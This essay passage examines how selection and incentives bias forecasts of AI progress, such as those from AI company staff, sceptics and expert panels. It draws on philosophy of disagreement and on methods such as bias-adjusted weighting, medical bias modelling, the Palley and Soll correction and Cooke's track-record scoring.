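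The forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves, which leaves room for bias. However, they have changed their forecasts in both directions. They pushed their dates back after publishing the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought them forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all of them thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

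The scenario was also never their median forecast. In a note added later, they explain that when they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for general AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because general AI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a couple of years before it. A pace of 75% therefore doesn't mean that their actual forecasts were too fast.

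These forecasters work outside the AI companies, so an employer's share price can't explain their short timelines, though selection might. On the evidence so far, their forecasts were closer to what happened than the panel's.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay that Anthropic cited, Amodei wrote that such a system could work on its own for days or weeks, and that its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

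Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, made this prediction checkable. It defined powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, do the same for the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and handle the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction clearly fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood's author gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

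As of December 2026, the prediction is still unresolved, but part of it has come true. Amodei's essay said that powerful AI could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and Claude has now helped prove the most famous one. But Williams points out that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

AI has sped up AI research without taking it over. To judge whether the prediction of powerful AI in March 2027 was on course, Redwood's author worked backwards from that date. On that timeline, research engineers would be working about five times as fast by September 2026, and AI would be doing virtually all research engineering by December. The author personally expected a speed-up of about two times by early 2027.

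METR's estimate isn't directly comparable because it covers the overall pace of AI progress, and engineering is only one part of that. A speed-up in engineering usually produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress. If the overall pace has doubled, events have moved faster than Redwood's author expected. But even Lifland and his colleagues, who now have some of the shortest timelines of any forecasters, think full automation of research is still to come.

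If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, that would be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgement, unless the company was more than 50% confident that it would. Redwood's author assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and gives a probability of 6%. A miss would therefore favour the author by 1.9 to 1 (94% against 50%), while an arrival in time would favour Anthropic by 8.3 to 1 (50% against 6%).

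Several of company leaders' shorter-term predictions have already failed. In 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by that September, and Redwood's author concluded that it wasn't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including this one. The others include Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

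This record looks terrible partly because the site tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI". These tend to be the boldest, so something like the optimizer's curse applies, and they are probably more likely to be too aggressive than the executives' other predictions. A fairer test would use every dated prediction that each executive made.

Todd suggests a rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. An error of up to a year is much smaller than the researchers' 28 years. But the comparison favors the leaders, because nobody yet knows how late some of their missed predictions will be. Musk's prediction is already a year late and could end up ten years late.

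### What a few linked outcomes can show

Most of these outcomes are linked, because better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, won the olympiad gold and brought in the revenue. A group that was right about those models would do well on all of these questions.

Multiplying the table's ratios for the tournament's four AI questions, as if the outcomes were independent, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, and so count as one, the odds are only about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio for a single question. The formula for the effective number of opinions gives a rough figure in between. With a correlation of 0.5, the four outcomes count as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds are about 5 to 1.

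Linked outcomes also make it hard to tell how badly a group erred. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities imply a 0.2% chance that all four would happen, which would suggest that the experts were far too pessimistic. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 8.6%, the same as for the olympiad gold alone, and the experts might just have been unlucky.

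Even if the experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate, the experts might not have good judgement, only a tendency to predict fast progress that happened to be right. Suppose AI progress in any two-year period is equally likely to be faster or slower than most people expect. A group that always predicts "faster" has a 25% chance of being right two periods in a row. A group with real insight, which calls each period correctly 80% of the time, has a 64% chance. The group with insight is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely to be right twice, however many benchmarks the forecasters predicted in each period. A slowdown would be much more informative, because only the group with insight would have a good chance of predicting it.

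The results so far show that a listener should not assume a selected group's forecasts are too early. In the earlier model, people who joined AI were 14 years too early because the population was right on average. If the population were instead 20 years too late, those who joined would still lean 14 years earlier than average, but they would be six years too late. They would be heavily selected and still more accurate than the people who never joined, and a listener who added 14 years to their forecast would make it 20 years too late.

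Forecasts of AI progress have a few dozen settled questions, most from the same four years, and measuring a bias properly takes far more. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. That was enough for researchers to see that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically off in some important areas.

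The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that general AI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

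## Are sceptics selected too, and is it fair to discount a view for its origin?

Adjusting the AI experts' forecasts in 2022 to offset their enthusiasm would have made the forecasts less accurate. Some people object that such adjustments are also unfair, because a belief's origin can't show that it is false.

A view's origin can't show that the view is false, but discounting the view doesn't assume that it can. A listener who decides that an employee would predict AI soon whether or not it was near gives the prediction a likelihood ratio of 1, so her own estimate doesn't change. She would commit the genetic fallacy only if she took the employee's prediction as evidence that AI is far away.

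### Cohen's choice of Oxford

Philosophers have debated this objection using a case from G. A. Cohen's own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction and Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on the world. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

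Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, considers several ways to dismiss the worry that a belief's origin gives us reason to doubt it. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could simply count the upbringing that helped her reach it as good luck. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, however good her reasons seem.

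Roger White argued in 2010 that a belief's origin undermines it only if it comes with evidence of error, and that in Cohen's case this evidence is the disagreement of other intelligent people. Vavova agrees that evidence of error is needed, but denies that it has to come from disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have a reason to doubt. So the staff of an AI company can't dismiss the worry by pointing out that they all agree.

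Vavova's own rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Vavova imagines a volunteer who reads data in a laboratory and concludes that pets help chronically ill patients. The researchers then tell the volunteer that they showed half the participants hidden images that biased their reading of the data. The volunteer can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pets do help. But someone who never took part needn't worry, even though something could always conceivably have biased them.

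The rule constrains both sides of the argument about AI staff. An engineer can't dismiss the influence of her shares by saying that powerful AI really is coming soon. Her critics need evidence that such incentives sway people like her, since it isn't enough to say that the shares might have swayed her. Murrie's experiment with forensic experts and the link between Google's share price and its staff's optimism are evidence of this kind, though neither involved AI timelines.

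Cohen had reason to worry because he thought the two schools trained philosophers equally well. One group of students had to be wrong, and it could as easily have been his. Vavova points out that he could have worried less if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, since Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

AI staff can also argue that they are better placed than outsiders because they work with unreleased models. The philosopher Schechter defines an irrelevant factor as one that has no bearing on whether a claim is true or whether a person has evidence for it. By that definition, an engineer's access to the models is relevant to her forecast, though her shares are not.

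### Keeping a belief and passing it on

Schechter was answering Elga (2008), who argues in *Lucky to be rational* that an irrelevant influence should lower a person's confidence only if it may have made her break her own standards of reasoning. His example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices how high she is flying. Lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgement while she feels well, so she should doubt the calculation even if it is correct. A student who accepts weak arguments because his professors make them is in a similar position. But if he learned different standards at Oxford than he would have at Harvard, and he applies them perfectly, Elga thinks he may keep his belief and consider himself lucky.

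An AI company could affect an engineer in either way. She might fail to check whether a colleague has picked a convenient starting point for a trend, though she normally checks for this. Or she might learn at work to trust trend lines more than the history of how slowly people adopt new technology. Elga would tell her to worry about the first effect but not the second.

Elga's reason is that if people needed independent grounds for trusting their own standards, they would end up doubting everything. Vavova's rule avoids this because people have to respond to evidence that they are unreliable, but they don't have to prove that they are reliable. Her rule seems better for the engineer, who can find out how often forecasts based on trend lines have come true.

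A listener can leave this dispute unsettled, because whether a person may reasonably hold a belief is a separate question from how much evidence her belief gives other people. Elga describes twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents tossed a coin when they were babies to decide which twin would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get the opposite treatment. Jill grew up to believe in God and Jack didn't. Elga thinks Jill may sometimes be reasonable in keeping her belief after she learns all this. But if the coin determined what she would believe, it would have done so whether or not God exists, so her belief has a likelihood ratio of 1 for everyone else.

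### The missing dissenters

Cohen and the twins were influenced. An engineer who already expected AI to arrive soon when she applied for her job doesn't have that problem, because the job didn't cause her belief. If there is a problem in her case, it is in how the group was formed.

Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, discuss a case of pure selection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. A tyrant who can see the future wants nobody ever to believe a certain claim, so he kills the 1,000 people who would have come to believe it. The 1,000 survivors all reject the claim. He has not changed anyone's mind, and each survivor may have reasoned well. But survivors who know what he did should not be reassured by their agreement.

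Barnett and Li explain this with coins that tend to land on the side showing the truth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each coin lands correctly 60% of the time. If ten coins are tossed to test a claim and all land on "false", the odds that the claim is false rise by a factor of 58. But if a tyrant destroyed ten other coins in mid-air because they were about to land on "true", the two sets of results cancel out and the odds don't change.

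They contrast this with merely knowing that another coin could land the other way. That is always true, so it is no reason to change one's mind. Missing opinions matter when a listener knows what they would have been and a fair sample would have had to include them.

Nathan Ballantyne's argument about "counterfactual philosophers" goes further. Pigliucci (2012) reports it from a talk in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*. Ballantyne asks philosophers to think of people who would have joined them if they had not died young or chosen another profession. He argues that if those people had examined a philosopher's best arguments, they would very likely have found good reasons to abandon some of them. He concludes that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that some of their beliefs are indefensible.

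One objection to Ballantyne's argument is that the missing philosophers might have agreed with the real ones. Ballantyne replies that sharing a method doesn't guarantee agreement. Pigliucci makes the more practical objection that nobody can consult people who don't exist, so philosophers can only go on answering the objections that real people raise. When Pigliucci put this to him, Ballantyne seemed to want the argument to make people humbler without making them complete sceptics.

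Pigliucci's complaint is much weaker for AI. Most of the people missing from AI companies are alive and work somewhere else, so researchers can ask them what they think. They may not all be sceptics. Some probably expect powerful AI soon but refuse to help build it because they think it is dangerous. If there are many such people, the timelines of company staff will be less unusual than the selection model implies.

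### Philosophers of religion

Defenders of selected experts often say that the experts joined their field because the evidence persuaded them. This is hard to check, for example among specialists in the philosophy of religion.

Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67% of those who answered the question about God accepted or leaned towards atheism, but warns against treating this majority as a verdict on religion. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, however, about 70% accepted or leaned towards theism.

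Expertise would explain this difference if the arguments for God are good and the specialists know them best, but selection would explain it equally well, since people who believe in God have more reason to spend a career on the subject.

The survey figures do show how strong selection or expertise would have to be on its own. At most 33% of all the philosophers were theists, because 67% were on the atheist side. For selection alone to produce a field that is 70% theist, theists would have to be at least 4.6 times as likely as other philosophers to choose it. For expertise alone to do so, the specialists who became theists would have to outnumber those who moved the other way by more than a third of the field. Selection seems easier to believe, because few atheists want to spend a career studying a being they think doesn't exist.

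Even if selection explains the whole difference, the specialists could still be right. Their critics have a similar problem, since the atheist majority mostly work on other subjects and may never have studied the best arguments. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites studies in which theists responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it, so neither side looks like a neutral judge.

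Knowing which specialists changed their minds after taking up the subject would help more than knowing what they believe now. If expertise explains their theism, more of them should have moved towards theism than away from it. Some similar evidence already exists for AI. The superforecasters, who did not choose a career in AI, moved towards the experts' view of its importance between 2025 and 2026. This makes it more likely that evidence also persuaded some of the people who did choose to work in AI.

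A group persuaded by evidence can still warrant some discount. If a hundred engineers joined because of the same published results, a listener who has already taken those results into account would count them twice if she also treated the engineers' agreement as evidence. Their agreement is useful to her if they understood the results better than she did, or if they have seen other results that she hasn't.

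### Who stays out

If optimists go into AI, the people who remain outside should lean slightly the other way, as AI Impacts accepts. In the earlier invented model, where the true date is 2050, the 10% who join the field predict a date 14 years too early on average, while the other 90% are only about a year and a half too late.

This is a good defence of outsiders in general, but not of the ones people usually hear from. Someone who thinks AI is decades away and finds the subject dull does not write a book about it. If the public sceptics in the model are the 10% of people with the latest forecasts, their average forecast will be 2064, which is as wrong as the joiners' 2036. If they are the latest 2%, it will be 2069. A journalist who balances an AI engineer with a famous sceptic has therefore interviewed two selected people, and the average of their forecasts will be right only if selection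 shifted them equally far in opposite directions.

Sceptics can have interests too, such as a book to sell or a reputation built on earlier predictions that AI would stall. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them. It is easy to debunk only one's opponents. A reader who discounts the engineers' views because they own shares, but doesn't discount the sceptics' views at all, will end up agreeing with the sceptics whatever the evidence.

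Enthusiasts can also be the ones who stay out. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without, chosen at random. Using AI made the tasks take 19% longer. METR started a larger version that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) reports that selection had made the results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study was missing the people who expected the most from AI.

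Those who did take part were also selective about their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save her one hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four. If she submits only the six, the experiment will measure a 10% time saving, when the saving across all ten is 26%.

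METR's raw results suggested that AI reduced task time by 18% among ten developers from the first study and by 4% among the new recruits. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large selection effect.

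The missing developers' enthusiasm doesn't show how much AI would have helped them, because METR's first study found that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Still, a listener who assumed that every group of volunteers in AI leans towards enthusiasm would have corrected this result in the wrong direction, because people drawn to jobs at AI companies by their belief in AI can, for the same reason, avoid an experiment that takes it away.

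### Where are the arguments against?

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted very high estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments about general AI, and that no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments. He was writing about risk, but the same could be true of arguments about timelines.

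Sempere quotes a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and even a fair-minded visitor may think they are winning. People who think AI risk is nonsense when they first hear about it usually go and do something else. If a believer presses them for reasons, their reasons will probably be weak and the believer will have good replies. The contest might be much closer if the sceptics had also spent years on the subject.

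Sempere also finds it suspicious that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many believers live, often become more worried about AI. He points out that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to many kinds of belief, including false ones. This claim about influence would need separate evidence, since people who move there may already be coming to agree.

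Sempere acknowledges weaknesses in his case. He was reacting largely to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. The colleague he quotes adds that one-sided arguing doesn't show a view to be wrong, because defenders of evolution built up similar resources against creationists. Early supporters of a new scientific theory would also fail the test, even if later evidence proved them right. Sempere himself put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and objected mainly to people who were almost certain of it.

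Critics replied that every widespread claim has some selection behind it. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but nobody concludes that they can't judge the longer ones. If both sides have argued about a question for decades, selection only means that a reader has to search a little longer for each side's best arguments. Critics added that if a claim were true and people had noticed, we would expect to find many arguments for it.

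One critic, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that its history doesn't fit the claim that it exists to spread alarm. The institute began by trying to bring about general AI as fast as possible, and its founder worked on this for a few years before deciding it was dangerous. A large early donor later stopped giving because he found the institute too gloomy. As with the heart researcher who reported side effects, a conclusion that disappoints a sponsor is better evidence than one that pleases them. But people who joined the institute later already knew what it believed.

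The critics' advice to examine the arguments is sound only if someone has written down the arguments against. Suppose there are twenty good arguments on each side of a question. Believers have worked on it for years and found eighteen of theirs, while sceptics have found four. A fair reader who studies everything in print will count eighteen against four on a question that is really even. Searching longer won't help her, because nobody has found the sceptics' other sixteen arguments yet. Someone would have to pay capable sceptics to look for them for long enough to get past their first reactions.

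This gap is probably smaller for AI timelines than it was for AI risk in 2023. Economists have long studied why new technologies take decades to raise productivity, and they didn't develop their arguments in response to AI companies. Results on benchmarks and in mathematics also don't depend on how many people argue for each side.

### When the argument is enough

Sometimes a reader can ignore the source completely. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer, as Williams reported, so nobody needs to discount it.

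Forecasts are harder to separate from the people who make them. AI Impacts notes that its argument about biased experts applies only to the extent that their predictions rest on personal judgement rather than explicit procedures that others can check. If an engineer predicts that AI will complete software tasks of a certain length by 2028 because that length has doubled at a steady rate, readers can repeat the calculation, and the engineer's shares no longer matter. But the shares could still have affected her decision to extend that trend rather than a slower one, or her view that longer software tasks will soon lead to AI that can do most mental work. Readers can check the calculation instead of discounting it, but they still need to discount the other two judgements unless they can assess those too.

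Many readers can't judge the arguments for themselves. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes its author's experience of reading rival theories of ancient history and finding each of them practically proven. Since some had to be wrong, the author decided to stop judging such arguments and to believe archaeology professors rather than people who write books about Venus being a comet.

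A reader's own conviction has a likelihood ratio, just as an expert's statement does. In an invented example, a specialist finds 80% of the arguments for true claims convincing and 20% of those for false ones. If an argument convinces her, that multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 4. A lay reader finds 95% of the arguments for true claims convincing and 90% of those for false ones, so his conviction multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. He learns little from finding an argument convincing, so he still needs to ask who made it and how they came to believe its conclusion.

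Deferring to professors is also less helpful here than in archaeology. Academics who study AI disagree about timelines, and some of those Field's team interviewed described pressure to sound sceptical. A lay reader therefore has to discount people on both sides, unless he has reason to trust his own judgement. He can test it by reading the best case for short timelines and the best case against, then rereading them in the opposite order a few weeks later. If the case he reads last convinces him both times, he should not rely on his judgement on this question.

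## How should selected and influenced forecasts be weighted in a combined estimate?

A listener who can't settle a question from the arguments has to combine forecasts from people on both sides, and she may distrust each side for a different reason. One workable procedure treats each group as a single source, however many people are in it. She first shifts the group's average by the bias she expects. Then she works out how far off the shifted average could still be:

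variance of a group = s² / n + b²

Here n is the number of people in the group, s is the standard deviation of their forecasts, and b is the standard deviation of her remaining uncertainty about the group's shared bias after the shift. Polling more people shrinks s² / n but does not change b², which is why a hundred like-minded colleagues have such a small effective number of opinions. Finally, she weights each group by 1 divided by its variance. If the groups' errors are independent, no other weights give a more accurate average.

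In an invented example, a hundred AI company employees and ten outside forecasters say when AI will outdo people at most mental work.

| | Employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10 |
| Average forecast | 2029 | 2045 |
| Spread of forecasts (s) | 4 years | 10 years |
| Uncertainty about shared bias (b) | 8 years | 6 years |
| Variance | 0.16 + 64 = 64.16 | 10 + 36 = 46 |
| Weight | 42% | 58% |

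Weighting each forecaster equally would give about 2030, because the employees outnumber the outsiders ten to one. The group weights give about 2038. If the listener also expects the employees' forecasts to be seven years too early, she first moves their average to 2036, which raises the combined estimate to about 2041.

That estimate will typically be off by about five years. If she had ignored shared bias, she would have given the employees 98% of the weight and estimated 2029, give or take five months. With the bias included, the size of the group hardly matters. A single employee would get 37% of the weight, and the other ninety-nine add only five percentage points.

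Now suppose the company's spokesman says 2027. The listener has little idea how far his statement is from the truth, so she sets b at 20 years. His forecast then gets about 6% of the weight and moves the combined estimate from 2041 to 2040. Even 6% may be too much. If he starts from what the staff believe and adds his own slant, a listener who has already heard the staff learns nothing more from him about the date and should give him no weight.

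Leaving a source out requires no separate rule. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a meta-analysis of diet and body fat, used the same approach. An assessor who thought studies of adults were irrelevant to children would mark a very wide range for the bias of those studies, which in effect gave the studies zero weight.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows the combined estimate for other assumptions about the employees. The forecasts are the same in every cell.

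| Uncertainty about the employees' bias | No shift | Employees moved 7 years later | Employees moved 14 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2033 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 8 years | 2038 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 16 years | 2043 | 2044 | 2045 |

The size of the shift matters most when the listener trusts the employees. If her uncertainty about their bias is 4 years, shifting their forecasts 14 years later changes the combined estimate by about ten years, but if her uncertainty is 16 years, the same shift changes it by only two.

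The outsiders' forecasts might be the ones to shift. Most forecasters have underestimated AI so far, including those with no stake in it. If the listener leaves the employees at 2029 and moves the outsiders seven years earlier, she gets 2034. The same 110 forecasts therefore support 2034 or 2041, depending on which group she thinks is off by seven years. If she can't decide, she should report both figures.

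Both groups may also have read the same papers and made the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the employees falls from 42% to 34%. With the seven-year shift, the combined estimate changes only slightly, to 2042, but its typical error rises from 5.2 years to 6.3.

She can also check her assumptions against the gap between the groups. With the figures in the first table, two groups would typically disagree by about 10 years, so a gap of 16 is unremarkable. If she had assumed she knew each group's bias to within two years, the expected gap would have been about four years. A gap of 16 would then strongly suggest that she had misjudged at least one group's bias.

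### Where medicine gets its bias estimates

The hard part is choosing the shift and b. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) faced the same problem in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, with eight studies of an injection meant to stop pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from making antibodies that could harm later babies. Only one study was a randomised trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years.

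Turner and colleagues wrote a short plan for an ideal version of each study. They used checklists to note where the real study fell short of the ideal, and where the ideal study differed from the question they wanted to answer. For each flaw separately, four of them then judged how large an effect it might produce if the injection did nothing. Each assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as not, which is roughly one standard deviation either side of the middle. The middle of the range gave the shift, and half its width gave the extra uncertainty.

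For employees of AI companies, the equivalent question is how many years too early their forecasts would be if AI were no closer than outsiders think. A listener who answers "between one and fifteen years" has chosen a shift of eight years, with an uncertainty of seven years either way.

Before the adjustment, the eight studies together suggested that the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies to 0.28 times what they would have been, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.46. After it, the estimate was 0.25, with a range of 0.11 to 0.56. The estimate moved little because some flaws had exaggerated the injection's effect and others had hidden part of it, but its variance almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision, as the hundred employees did in the example, because allowing for bias reduces precision most when a source has very little random error.

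Turner and colleagues warn assessors not to judge a bias by the result itself. For AI forecasts, the listener should therefore write down the shift and b before she looks at the dates, because otherwise she may find more bias in the forecasts she dislikes.

They also distinguish additive biases, which are the same size whatever the true value, from proportional biases, which grow with it. Suppose employees expect AI in three years. If their forecasts are always seven years too early, the corrected forecast is ten years. If they always halve the time remaining, it is six. For a forecast of twelve years, the same corrections give 19 and 24 years. A listener who has measured a group's bias on short forecasts needs to know whether it is additive or proportional before using it to correct long ones.

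An older method gives each type of study a fixed score. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a version that gave randomised trials a weight of 1, patient registry studies 0.5, and case series 0.2. Turner and colleagues consider quality scores inadequate, partly because the scores ignore the direction of a bias. Giving every AI company employee half weight has the same flaw, since it doesn't adjust the dates they forecast.

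The direction of a sponsor's bias is often easier to determine than its size. Villner and Bottai cite a model by Dias and colleagues in which bias can be assumed to favour whichever treatment the study's sponsor sells. When nobody has measured the size of the bias, experts have to guess it, and Villner and Bottai note that the experts' mistakes will carry over into the result. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* found that such opinions matched data-based assessments moderately well. Turner's four assessors reached similar answers, with odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, but they were co-authors who had discussed the papers together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be.

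Measured biases are a better basis for weights where they exist. One group cited by Villner and Bottai adjusted observational studies because separate research had found that the median study overstated the treatment's effect by 30%. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) presents ways to combine such measurements with expert opinion about a particular trial. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI employees' long-range forecasts.

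### When a correction removes knowledge

To correct for allegiance, psychotherapy researchers can rate each research team's allegiance to a therapy, fit a line relating the ratings to the trial results, and use the line to estimate what a team with no allegiance would have found. If devoted teams found that their therapy beat its rival by 0.4 standard deviations, and neutral teams found a difference of 0.1, the correction would subtract 0.3 from every devoted team's result.

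This correction is right only if the whole 0.3 is bias. Some teams may have become devoted to the therapy because earlier evidence favoured it, as Leykin and DeRubeis argued, or they may deliver it more skilfully. The correction would then remove part of the therapy's real effect, and the line fitted to the data would look the same as if the whole 0.3 were bias.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI employees. In the main example, their forecast is 2029, 16 years earlier than the outsiders' forecast of 2045. If the listener treats the whole gap as bias, she moves the employees' forecast to 2045, and the combined estimate is 2045 whatever weights she uses. If the employees revise their forecast to 2027 next year, she shifts it by 18 years and gets 2045 again, so nothing they learn can change her estimate.

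She could instead admit that she doesn't know what the gap consists of, since only outcomes can show how much of it was an error. If she thinks it equally likely that all 16 years are bias and that none of them are, the expected bias is eight years, with a standard deviation of eight, and the combined estimate is about 2042.

### Correcting for who answered

Pollsters routinely reweight responses to correct for bias in who answers a survey. Karger and colleagues did so for the economists in their study of AI's economic effects. Of the economists who took part, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the pool they were invited from. North Americans made up 35% of the participants and 55% of the pool. Weighting on location alone would count each North American about 1.6 times and each European about 0.7 times.

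The researchers weighted the economists' forecasts on both experience and location. This made the growth forecasts a little more conservative and the forecasts of the size of the labour force more extreme, but the changes were well within the uncertainty of the results.

Reweighting makes the combined estimate less precise, because it gives some people's answers more weight than others'. With the weights for location alone, 69 economists would be about as informative as 59 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also works only if the people who answered resemble those of the same experience and location who didn't. If enthusiasts of every age on every continent are more likely to reply, the average will still be too enthusiastic after weighting by age and continent.

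Even if every employee of an AI company answered a survey, the results would still describe only people who had chosen to work there, which is a more basic problem than missing replies.

### Palley and Soll's second question

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) presents a way to reduce the error from shared information without knowing what that information was. Each person gives a forecast and also guesses the average of everyone else's forecasts.

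An invented example shows why the guess helps. Suppose several colleagues have all read public evidence that points to 2030. Each also has private evidence, which on average points to the true date, 2040. They weight the two equally, so their average forecast is 2035. A colleague guessing the others' forecasts knows they have read the public evidence but can't see their private evidence. His best guess is that their private evidence points to about 2035, like his own forecast, so he expects them to forecast about 2032.5, halfway between 2030 and 2035.

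The average forecast is later than the average guess, and this reveals which way the private evidence points. The simplest form of the correction moves the average forecast further in that direction, by the size of the gap:

corrected forecast = 2 × average forecast − average guess

This gives 2037.5, which closes half the remaining distance to the truth. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes moving twice as far, to three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess, which gives exactly 2040 here. Rilling proves that, with a large crowd that fits the model, this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a greater expected squared error than the plain average.

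Rilling tested the larger correction on data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated the calories in pictured meals, the price of groceries, the bias of a coin, the winners of basketball games and the answers to trivia questions. The correction beat the plain average in all twelve experiments and every other method in eight. In one of the coin experiments, the typical error fell from 12.8 percentage points to 9.4.

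The correction is weaker when nearly all the evidence is public. Suppose the colleagues give the public evidence nine times as much weight as their private evidence. Their average forecast is 2031 and their average guess is 2030.1, so Rilling's version gives only 2032.8. Someone who knew the true weights could add ten times the gap between those averages to the average forecast and reach 2040, but an error of a tenth of a year in the average guess would move that answer by a year.

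Selection is a more serious problem because the model assumes that everyone's evidence is right on average. Suppose selection makes all the colleagues' forecasts ten years too early, and they expect the same bias in one another. Their own forecasts and their guesses about their colleagues' forecasts then both move by ten years. The gap between the two doesn't change, so the correction doesn't remove the bias.

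Using Palley and Soll's method to correct for selection can even make the estimate worse. In the survey on digital minds, the AI research and policy experts guessed that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. Applied roughly to those medians, the simple correction raises the estimate to 68% and Rilling's raises it to 86%. But if the experts guessed too low because they didn't realise how unusual their group was, the estimate should be corrected downwards. The method suits colleagues who share evidence, and a listener should not use it to correct for how they came to join the group.

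### Weights from track records

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. In his method, set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, experts answer each question with three figures that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

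Cooke then calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Over twenty questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges about twice. An expert for whom it falls outside four times, twice on each side, scores 0.62. An expert for whom it falls outside ten times, five on each side, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, but gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, however narrow their ranges.

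This procedure doesn't depend on why an expert leans one way. A believer and a paid advocate who give the same answers to the test questions get the same weight. If someone answers those questions honestly but shades their public forecasts, the weight will be too high. The test questions should therefore carry the same incentives as the forecast the listener wants to use.

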